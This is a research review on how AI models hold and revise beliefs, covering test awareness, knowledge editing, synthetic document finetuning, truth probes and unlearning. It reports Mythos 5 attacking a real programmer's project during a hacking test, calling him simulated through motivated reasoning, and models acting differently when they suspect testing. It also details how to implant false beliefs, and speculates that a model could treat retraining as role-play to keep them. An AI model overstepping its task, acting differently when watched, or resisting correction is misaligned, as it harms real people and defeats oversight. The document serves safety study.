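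Models now mention much more often that they might be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported a rate of 1 to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for a later experimental model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) reported that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. These rates come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

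Considering a possibility is also different from being certain of it. A model that thought in every run that there was a 5% chance it was being tested would score 100% on such a measure, yet its belief would be easy to revise. Järviniemi and colleagues counted separately how often a model raised the idea that its surroundings were simulated and how often it accepted this as a working premise. In 89% of runs of their exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. Because the results really were fabricated, even the 89% rate shows only that Astra was confident, not that it would have resisted contrary evidence.

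*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses for Mythos 5.2. A judge scores each test conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that signs of test awareness inside the model connect to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed those choices. None of these measures shows whether evidence would change a model's belief that it is being tested.

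### Does the belief yield to evidence?

Researchers got a test case by accident in July 2026, when UK AISI set Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network but left it connected to the real internet. The model tried to insert malicious code into an outside programmer's project and described the programmer as a simulated persona. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

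Testers sometimes give a model the false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July case in a simulator so that nothing the model did could cause harm. They stopped the recording just before the attack and replaced the model's earlier work with a summary, as software for long tasks often does. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, each indicating that the programmer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the internet was real. In some runs they asked Mythos 5 about the programmer, and in others they let it continue its task.

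The additions changed Mythos 5's answers much more than its actions. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it went on with the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

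A fixed belief that the programmer was simulated would explain the attacks but not the answers. It seems more likely that the belief did not drive the attacks. In many runs where models attacked, their reasoning never mentioned harm to real people. When Mythos 5 argued that the programmer was simulated, its arguments were often worthless. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the programmer was an AI. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file has a Bayes factor of about 1.

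The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the programmer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often as the task went on, although it had found no new evidence for it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect.

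The replay really was a simulation, which complicates the interpretation. A model that noticed this might have told the questioner what the summary implied and then acted on its own, correct, view that nobody would get hurt. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay for this reason. They think the problem was small for Mythos 5, but their main evidence for this is the model's own reasoning.

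Five other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps because it more often suspected it was being tested. Hobbhahn reports a similar effect in other experiments, where suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert misbehavior and strengthening that awareness reduced it.

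Believing it is being tested can therefore make a model more or less careful, depending on what it thinks the test is for. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, but one that believes it is in a hacking exercise with simulated targets may see no reason to hold back. Anthropic tries to make this belief matter less by advising Claude, in its written guidance, to act as if the consequences may be real even when it thinks it is being tested. A model that followed this advice could have decided to leave the programmer alone without first working out whether he existed.

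## Which beliefs resist knowledge editing?

Models resist knowledge editing most when the new claim contradicts basic facts about the world, such as how gravity works. Developers can replace less central beliefs, such as the result of a state referendum, by training a model on thousands of documents that all treat the new claim as true. The model may then defend the false claim when someone argues against it, but a contrary search result still changes many of its answers.

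Knowledge editing means changing a model's weights so that it treats a chosen statement as true or false. Much of the evidence on how deep such changes go comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The paper used several methods to implant 24 false facts in a language model, then compared the implanted facts with those the model had learned in ordinary training.

### Prompts, direct edits and synthetic documents

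The simplest method states the false fact in the system prompt without changing the weights. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and kept the one that worked best. The belief should disappear when the prompt is removed, so this method served mainly as a comparison.

Direct edits treat part of the network as a lookup table. A layer receives a list of numbers, called a key, that represents a subject such as "the capital of France". The layer's weight matrix W turns the key into another list, the value, which leads the model to say "Paris". Researchers first locate a layer that seems to hold the fact, by disturbing the model's activations and checking where restoring them brings back the right answer. They then choose a value v* that would make the model say "Rome" and change the matrix by an amount ΔW so that the old key k produces it:

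(W + ΔW) k = v*

ROME, a method from 2022, makes one such change at a time, and its successor MEMIT makes many together. The difficulty is that keys overlap. Suppose the key for France is (1, 1) and the key for some other fact is (1, 0). The smallest change that gives the first key its new value also moves the second key's value half as far. AlphaEdit, a later method built on MEMIT, therefore permits only changes that leave a large set of reference keys alone:

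ΔW k₀ = 0 for every reference key k₀

In the example, AlphaEdit would leave the other fact unchanged because it would act only through the second coordinate, where that fact's key is zero. Slocum and colleagues computed this restriction from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on generated documents that present a claim as true, without trying to find where the model stores the fact. Developers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including the claim's background and consequences. A language model turns this description into thousands of news articles, textbook pages and research papers, and revises each one. The developers then train the target model on these documents the same way it was trained on its original text. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each,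 which cost roughly $80 to generate.

Training only on these documents made the model mention the implanted fact in largely unrelated conversations. To limit this, Slocum and colleagues added 40,000 ordinary web pages and began every synthetic document with a fixed marker, so the model learned to mention the fact mainly after the marker. Unless noted otherwise, they used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and implanted one fact at a time.

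### Facts that direct edits could not implant

The 24 false facts fell into four grades of plausibility. The "cutoff" is the date at which the model's training text ends.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
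| Event after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 |

The last group is an easy test because nothing in the model's training text contradicted those claims. The real events were also often so surprising that the model assigned the false versions a higher probability even before editing.

Slocum and colleagues first tested generality, meaning whether the model uses an implanted fact when nobody asks about it directly. One egregious claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the edited model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped answers that did not clearly fit either.

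Models given a fact in their prompt and models trained on it by SDF both used it widely, but less so in practical tasks when the fact was egregious. A model trained to believe a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though all the training documents were in English.

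AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, leaving the model no coherent story to reason from. This was partly because the method links one subject to one object, whereas the test facts were whole narratives, which Slocum and colleagues had to break into single sentences. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but a longer one makes the key less specific, because the activations at the end of the subject also reflect all the words before it. Writing many more versions of each sentence didn't help.

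These results suggest that a developer can't use direct edits to correct a belief that comes with reasons and consequences. The edits may still work for what their inventors designed them to do, such as swapping one capital city for another.

### Beliefs that survived challenge

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that assumed the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

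Models given the false claim only in their prompt often stopped asserting it. When one of them was told to rely on what it really believed, it correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment. The AlphaEdit model did the same. The SDF model answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, although 59% of voters had rejected it, and it repeated this answer when asked to find the falsehood in its own account.

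The debates were a weaker test than they seem. In the published Kansas debate, the opposing model argued that such a narrow margin was unlikely to have brought an abortion ban into force immediately. But a law that passes narrowly has the same force as one that passes easily, so this argument has a Bayes factor close to 1, and a model that sincerely believed the amendment had passed would be right to keep believing it.

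Egregiously false beliefs were less robust. The model trained on the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. SDF models also seldom chose egregious falsehoods when researchers showed them the true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely. Training had added a false answer without removing the true one, and the form of the question determined which one the model gave.

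Longer reasoning had almost no effect on implanted beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in the model and used four methods to lengthen its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth for egregious facts but towards the falsehood for plausible ones. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

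Slocum and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for reasoning from what they know but rarely for questioning it. If so, models trained to examine their own beliefs might do better. In any case, 1,200 tokens is a short deliberation.

### Truth probes

Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes to check whether the models represented the implanted facts as true. One common kind of probe averages the activations for known true statements and for known false ones, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction:

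w = average for true statements − average for false statements

The probe then estimates the probability that a new statement is true as σ(w · a). Here a is the list of activations for that statement, w · a measures how far a lies along the direction w, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Slocum and colleagues used a related method, logistic regression. They trained their standard probe on 200 statements unrelated to the implanted facts, each assigning something to a category, such as calling an airline a company. They then tested the probe on pairs of statements, one true and one implanted. For most facts below the egregious grade, it classified the implanted statement as true and the true statement as false.

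A standard probe gave similar results for models taught a fact through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) and models that had the fact only in their prompt. Because the prompted models often dropped the fact when challenged, passing the probe is poor evidence of a deep belief. Adding a warning about false training separated the two groups somewhat, lowering the probe's scores more for prompted models than for SDF models.

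An adversarial probe is a stricter test of whether implanted falsehoods resemble truths, because it is trained to find any direction in the activations that separates the two. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. They included the implanted true facts to keep the probe from simply learning to recognize synthetic documents.

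This probe classified most implanted falsehoods as false. It failed on all the events after the cutoff and on three of the five events before it. The probe could not distinguish the model's representations of those eight falsehoods from its representations of real knowledge.

A probe can succeed by using any difference that training leaves behind, so its success doesn't show that the model secretly knows the truth. Slocum and colleagues broke their probe's direction down into features with recognizable meanings. Some concerned falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and wrong geography, while others responded to how normal or conventional something was. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" about the implanted facts far more often than ordinary web pages use such words, so the probe may have partly detected surprise instead of falsehood. A model could represent a fact as surprising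 and still believe it, as a person can.

Another of these features, which is harder to explain away, responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as how much helium it would take to lift an elephant, and counted towards "false". The model may therefore have stored some implanted facts partly as hypotheticals. To settle this, a tester would have to check whether storing facts this way affects the model's behaviour, for example by suppressing the feature and seeing whether the model then defends the facts more firmly.

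### What makes a belief hard to replace

The best predictor of whether an edit would succeed was the probability the model assigned to the false fact before editing. Slocum and colleagues gave the unedited model a choice between the true and false versions of each fact and recorded the log-probability of the false one. Across the 24 facts, this explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of success (r² ≈ 0.6). The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 were much less predictive, which suggests that a developer planning an edit should look at token probabilities instead.

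Harder facts also took more training. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and for egregious facts it kept growing after that. Belief in egregious facts also depended more on the variety of documents. One such fact was that programmers commonly write "ignore below" in their code and that reviewers then skip what follows. When the researchers kept the amount of training constant but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50%. Belief in the more plausible facts barely fell.

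The quality of the evidence had little effect. Crediting the claims to well-known institutions worked no better than crediting them to invented ones or to nobody. The documents worked better when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, although the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked.

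Training seems to change these beliefs mostly through consistent repetition. A Bayesian, by contrast, would not count documents from one author as independent evidence, and would give almost no weight to a document that included a statement that it was false. Relying on repetition makes it easier for developers to correct a model, because the correction doesn't have to be convincing. But consistent errors in the training text can also implant false beliefs, as Xu and colleagues found when they trained models on text about invented creatures.

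Only one of the warnings reliably kept the model from adopting the belief. It was a system prompt in the training conversations that called the facts false but told the model to pretend they were true. When that prompt was removed after training, the model no longer expressed the belief. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If they are right, a model that treated its own retraining as role-play could keep its beliefs, but they didn't observe any model doing this unprompted.

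An extreme credence doesn't necessarily protect a belief from retraining, according to *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong forum post. Its experiments used SDF to implant three false claims in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and measured the models' credences with a probe.

| Implanted claim | 3B model, before and after | 8B model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
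| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 27% → 80% | 9% → 47% |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 94% → 99% | 85% → 94% |
| The results of sums depend on where one is | 68% → 89% | 40% → 94% |

The larger model's credence in the cake instructions was still slightly below 0.5 after 40,000 documents. The experiments also covered statements that the implanted claims would make more or less likely, such as that schools had updated their science lessons. For these statements, credences near 0 or 1 moved more than those near 0.5.

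This doesn't contradict the finding that implausible facts are harder to implant, since it concerns related statements rather than the claims themselves. The readings may also be unreliable. Before any training, the probe put the smaller model's credence that arithmetic varies by location at 68%, which is hard to take literally. After training, its readings for plain truths and falsehoods also generally moved closer together. If training on falsehoods blurs the signal the probe measures, extreme readings will move towards the middle even where no belief has changed.

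Larger models have not resisted SDF more. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and belief stayed level or rose with size. Belief was strongest in GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried, though they trained it on synthetic conversations because OpenAI offered no way to train it on documents. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing SDF didn't weaken the beliefs either. But GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and these trends may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

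### How hard the new belief is to revise

Implanted beliefs hold up better against argument than against evidence. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out known facts that conflicted with an implanted belief, the SDF models usually kept both. They often said the matter required "a nuanced understanding" without explaining how both could be true.

The researchers then placed the models in a simulated agent task, where each model appeared to have just run a web search that returned a detailed account of the true facts. This reduced belief in the implanted fact substantially, and more than any other way they tried of presenting the evidence. The same text had less effect when it came from a user, though the effect was larger if the user sounded confident and authoritative. It had the least effect in the system prompt.

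They also ran the test in reverse, by giving the unedited model search results that supported the false fact. For most kinds of fact, this moved the unedited model towards the falsehood about as far as true results had moved the SDF model towards the truth. An implanted falsehood was therefore roughly as easy to dislodge as the knowledge it had replaced. That's reassuring about implanted beliefs, but it's less reassuring that the models seem to follow whatever a search returns. Some of the movement may not be belief revision, because a model can repeat what a page says without believing it.

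Under the working definition, then, these implanted beliefs are not effectively unrevisable in a system that can search the web. The answer could be different for a system that works only from its own knowledge. If such a system had picked up a false belief from consistent errors in its training text, its operators could ask it to reflect, warn it that its training was faulty or argue with it for several turns, and it might hold on through all of them. They would still have the option of retraining. Slocum and colleagues did not report trying to train an implanted falsehood out again, but if plausibility governs how easily a fact takes hold, restoring the truth should often be easier than implanting the falsehood was. (Whether knowledge that developers remove by training stays removed is a separate problem.)

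Developers would also have to find the false belief first. Models could seldom name the implanted fact when told that they had recently learned something false. Asking whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs often revealed it, probably because the documents had presented the fact as surprising. Ordinary text may not present its errors that way, so the same question might not reveal errors that a model learned from it.

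### Belief or role-play

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F from one playing a character who believes it, since both can answer, act and argue the same way. It argues that language models have a collection of tendencies to behave as if they believed something, rather than crisp beliefs that a tester could check. The post considers using harmful claims as a test, on the theory that a model would refuse to play along with a claim it thought both false and dangerous, but concludes that this doesn't fully work either.

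Slocum and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing an SDF model with an unedited model told to pretend that a false fact was true, in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The pretending model often went back to the truth. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the SDF model was much more likely to keep giving the false answer. The pretending model also did badly when told to scrutinize its own reasoning, while the SDF model mostly kept to the false fact.

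These comparisons make it unlikely that SDF models are pretending the way a model does when prompted to, but they can't rule out a role trained in so thoroughly that the model never steps out of it. That distinction matters less to someone who has to correct the system, because a role that persists even when it causes harm is as much of a problem as a belief.

The same difficulty applies to beliefs that were not implanted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that checking whether SDF has worked requires essentially the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model believes something. It predicts that whether a belief changes with context depends much more on the belief's subject than on how the model acquired it. Results on implanted facts may therefore be a fair guide to how beliefs on similar subjects behave when models learn them in the usual way.

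### Damage to other knowledge

A belief can also resist editing in the sense that replacing it ruins something else. For *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025), Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues trained small models from the GPT-2 family on 2,000 simple facts, such as a person's mother tongue, and then on 1,000 new ones. When the new facts didn't contradict the old ones, the models still got about 93% of the old ones right, and above 98% when the researchers changed only neurons that earlier training had used little.

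Training the models on 1,000 statements that contradicted facts they had just learned caused their accuracy on the 2,000 unrelated old facts to collapse. Restricting the changes to little-used neurons didn't prevent this. As few as 10 to 100 contradictions were enough to push accuracy below 60%, and a later version of the paper reports losses of up to 80% of unrelated knowledge. The contradictory facts also took about twice as many passes through the data to learn. ROME and MEMIT struggled under the same conditions.

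If this held for all models, correcting a false belief by retraining would be dangerous, since a correction always contradicts something the model has learned. But the models Clemente and colleagues tested were several years old, and the largest had 6 billion parameters. They trained on bare statements, without other text to help the models retain old facts. Slocum and colleagues changed one belief at a time in a model more than ten times as large, and half of their training data was ordinary web pages. Their SDF models could still hold long, coherent conversations on many subjects, so the damage can't have been nearly as bad, although this is a much looser check than testing 2,000 specific facts.

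In the LessWrong experiments, models of intermediate size showed milder damage. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average probe reading was 0.88 higher for plain truths than for plain falsehoods. Implanting one false claim reduced this gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the claim. Training on customer service dialogues left the gap unchanged, but training on correct mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so an unfamiliar kind of text may be enough to reduce it, even without false claims.

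Training can also have side effects on behavior. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on politically liberal or conservative conversations. The shift in the models' answers was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias, which a developer would have missed by checking only questions close to those topics.

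Clemente and colleagues propose detecting contradictions before training a model on them. A simple classifier used the model's activations, and how training would change its weights, to classify statements as new, familiar or contradictory. It was about 95% accurate for a model with its original training and over 99% accurate for one trained further on the test facts. Developers could then handle the contradictory statements separately, perhaps by keeping both claims with their dates. People did something similar when astronomers reclassified Pluto, learning that it no longer counted as a planet without forgetting that it once had.

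### No agreed standard for a good edit

Judging whether an edit fell short requires knowing what the model should have believed afterwards. Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with model editing, and several concern this question. Suppose a developer edits a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and no accepted theory determines how the model should divide its credence among these possibilities.

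The right response to an edit also depends on what else the model believes. Hase and colleagues give the example of someone checking whether all ravens are black, who has seen every object in the world except one. If the last object is a green apple, that settles the question, but the same apple would be almost no evidence if billions of objects were still unseen. Two models could therefore respond differently to the same edit and both be rational. A tester who doesn't know a model's background beliefs can't tell whether an odd conclusion comes from those beliefs or from a faulty edit.

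Missing context makes this problem worse. A typical edit tells the model that the Space Needle is in London without giving a source or reason, so the model can't judge whether someone moved the tower, built a copy or made a mistake. Hase and colleagues also question whether a little training on such prompt-answer pairs would engage any ability the model has to revise its beliefs sensibly. The SDF experiments support this doubt, since labeling the training documents as false made so little difference.

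The detailed world descriptions in SDF avoid part of the problem by fixing the consequences in advance. For the wrong law of gravity, the description can specify whether the length of the year changes or something keeps it the same. Testers can then check the model's answers against the description. But this measures how faithfully the model learned one particular story, and a different story built around the same claim would make different answers correct.

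The gap is widest for the beliefs that most resist editing. Hase and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes a model believe the moon is made of cheese. Nobody can say what should follow from such a claim, including whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. When a model accepts such a claim in one answer and rejects it in the next, as the SDF models did with gravity, there is no agreed set of correct answers for scoring the failure.

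## Do beliefs removed by further training come back?

Developers can train a model to stop stating a fact, but the fact often comes back after further training, even on text that doesn't contain it. In such cases the earlier training probably only suppressed the fact, leaving it in the model's weights. The evidence is more mixed for general tendencies, such as how a model acts when its own goals conflict with its developers' instructions.

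### What unlearning changes

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text. Developers collect a forget set of examples to remove and a retain set of examples to keep. One simple method, gradient difference, then trains the model to minimize:

loss = −(error on the forget set) + α × (error on the retain set)

The minus sign rewards the model for wrong answers on the forget set, and α sets how much weight goes to preserving the rest of its knowledge. Other methods scramble the model's activations on forget-set text or train it on wrong answers.

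This formula measures only the model's output, so training can satisfy it without erasing anything, perhaps by adding something that blocks the answer. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for such blocks by estimating how strongly each neuron pushed the model towards or away from an answer it had been trained to forget. Most of the unlearning methods they tried increased the push away from the answer more than they reduced the push towards it.

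In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal strictly. The final weights must have zero mutual information with the removed fact. For example, unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, had it been founded in 1949.

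### Retraining on some of the facts

Nobody can check that definition directly, so Deeb and Roger proposed a test. A tester makes the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrains it on some of them, and asks it about the rest. Because the facts are unrelated, retraining on some can't teach the model the others. If the model recalls those others anyway, they must have remained in its weights after the unlearning.

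Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with facts such as the years of 20th-century events. They divided each collection into five groups of 157 questions, retrained on four groups and tested the fifth. Their measure was:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

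For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was above 88% for all three unlearning methods. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger made the unlearning so strong that accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep fell to 25%, yet the years the model had been trained to forget still came back.

The birthdays of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before, were easier to remove. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently taught facts are less deeply stored in the model. If so, an experiment that teaches a model a fact and then removes it can make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for older knowledge.

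They also checked that the test could find knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test could still miss facts that a method had hidden separately in different parts of the network, because unblocking one fact would then not unblock the others. Facts that don't return after retraining may therefore still be in the weights.

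### Results from 2025 and 2026

Yang and colleagues repeated the test on ordinary facts about celebrities, such as which country Donald Trump comes from. They used two 3-billion-parameter models, which answered none of the questions about the forgotten facts correctly after unlearning. They then retrained each model on 10% or 30% of those facts and tested it on the rest.

| Unlearning method | Llama 3.2, retrained on 10% | Llama 3.2, retrained on 30% | Qwen2.5, retrained on 10% | Qwen2.5, retrained on 30% |
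|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (no retain set) | 68% | 73% | 53% | 67% |
| Scrambled activations (RMU) | 53% | 76% | 42% | 47% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 28% | 43% |
| Negative preference optimization | 18% | 19% | 23% | 48% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 14% | 5% | 29% |

SSIUU is Yang and colleagues' own method, which adds a penalty for creating new neurons that suppress the answer. It had the lowest figures, but the differences between the better methods are uncertain because scores such as 4.76%, or 1 in 21, suggest that each test used only a few dozen questions. Guessing would probably get about a third of them right, so only the higher figures clearly show facts returning. The Qwen model that had unlearned the facts by gradient ascent still got 64% right after training on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to them.

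In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) investigated what kind of text brings unlearned facts back. They started with a Llama 2 model trained on the biographies of 200 invented authors and applied unlearning to ten of them. They then retrained some copies of the model on questions about the same ten authors that didn't ask for their names, such as where one was born. They retrained other copies on questions asking for the full names of different authors. Finally, they asked each copy for the ten authors' full names.

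Training on questions about other authors restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors, even though the questions about other authors didn't contain those names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored nothing, while questions in the same form about other authors restored names within a few training steps. The names must still have been stored in the model, because it couldn't have produced an invented name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti by chance. Like the birthdays, these names had been taught recently, so recently taught facts are not always as easy to remove as the birthdays were.

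Unlearning may have partly blocked a sentence form instead of the knowledge itself, so that training on the same form removed the block. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that fewer names returned when they rewrote the forget set in many different forms before unlearning. In a separate test on Harry Potter trivia, training on meaningless filler text brought back about as much as training on descriptions of Harry Potter, given the same training budget.

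### Comparison with a model that never knew

Suppression isn't the only reason a model might relearn quickly. The retraining text may contain hints, or the model may have general skills that make the material easy to learn. Unlearning may also have damaged the model's ability to answer questions at all, in which case almost any training would help. Testers can separate these causes from suppression by giving the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts:

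excess return = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining − accuracy of the never-trained model after the same retraining

In the birthday experiment where Deeb and Roger knew that the facts were hidden, the excess was about 52 percentage points (83% − 31%). Hints and general skills would have helped both models, so they can't explain the excess.

Comparing an unlearned model with one never trained on the removed material can also reverse the conclusion about whether unlearning worked. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators that had unlearned one category of picture. Every unlearned model regained less of the category than a model never trained on it when the pictures were handwritten digits, but more when they were celebrity faces. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses the same comparison for knowledge-graph embeddings, simple models that store facts as links between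 people, places and things. It cites earlier work on image classifiers in which training on the retained pictures restored the forgotten categories for most unlearning methods, but not in a model retrained without those categories.

A model that was never trained on the material can also serve as a target for unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured how far unlearned models' answers were from those of a model retrained without the forgotten material, where a distance of 0 means identical answers. On questions about invented authors, methods that push the model away from its old answers ended 0.7 to 1.2 away from the retrained model. Methods designed to restore the model's earlier state ended about 0.1 away.

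Even if a model's answers perfectly matched those of a model that had never learned a belief, that wouldn't prove the belief had been removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models trained from scratch. They trained a model that knew English and Korean to imitate an English-only model on both languages until their outputs were almost the same. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same thing happened in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the removed skills and addition and subtraction as the retained ones.

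They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. It gave the same outputs as the formerly bilingual model but learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The formerly bilingual model's extra speed must therefore have come from something left in its old weights. Familiarity with Korean characters and grammar could have helped, even without knowledge of particular Korean sentences. For a single belief, the return of specific held-out facts is stronger evidence than the quick return of a whole skill.

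This result suggested a remedy. When Lee and colleagues trained a fresh network to imitate an unlearned model, it picked up what the unlearned model did but much less of what its weights still held, and it resisted relearning far better. A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch without the unwanted material, and producing it took 60 to 80% as much compute. This procedure may therefore remove a belief that survives ordinary further training, but something that takes so much compute would hardly count as an ordinary correction.

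Checks that need less computation are less conclusive. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total change in a model's weights is a poor guide to forgetting, because a large change may mostly damage knowledge developers wanted to keep. It instead checks whether the change falls on the weights that matter most for the forgotten material. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examines image classifiers without retraining them. It switches the internal features for a forgotten category back on and treats the category as suppressed if the classifier recognizes it again.

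For large language models, the full comparison would require repeating the original training without one fact, which is too expensive. Researchers instead use invented facts that they add late in training, but these may be the easiest to remove.

Most of this work concerns facts that developers wanted to delete. Correcting a false belief means replacing it, so the corrected model should be compared with one that learned the correct version from the start. If retraining on some of the old errors brings back others in the corrected model but not in the comparison model, the correction only suppressed them. Deeb and Roger's training on wrong answers came closest to replacing facts, and it too left most of the original facts recoverable. But it used several conflicting wrong answers to each question. Synthetic document finetuning uses one consistent account, and might leave less of the old belief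 behind.

### Elasticity

If later training mostly covers up what a model learned first, models might drift back towards their original training whenever anyone trains them further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They explain it by the size of the datasets. A model's original training uses vastly more text than the later training that shapes its behaviour, and they argue that a further disturbance costs the smaller dataset more. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less:

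size of dataset 1 × loss of fit to dataset 1 = size of dataset 2 × loss of fit to dataset 2

If the original dataset is 1,000 times larger than the later one, the model's fit to the later one should worsen about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the original. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. It also assumes the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another.

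In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of three models at successive stages of further training, then trained the copies of each model to imitate one another. Training error was lower when a later copy imitated an earlier one than when an earlier copy imitated a later one, for all three models and all three datasets.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training wrote more positively at first, but a small number of negative reviews made their positivity fall faster, and it ended up lower than in models with less positive training. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its original state and resisting further change.

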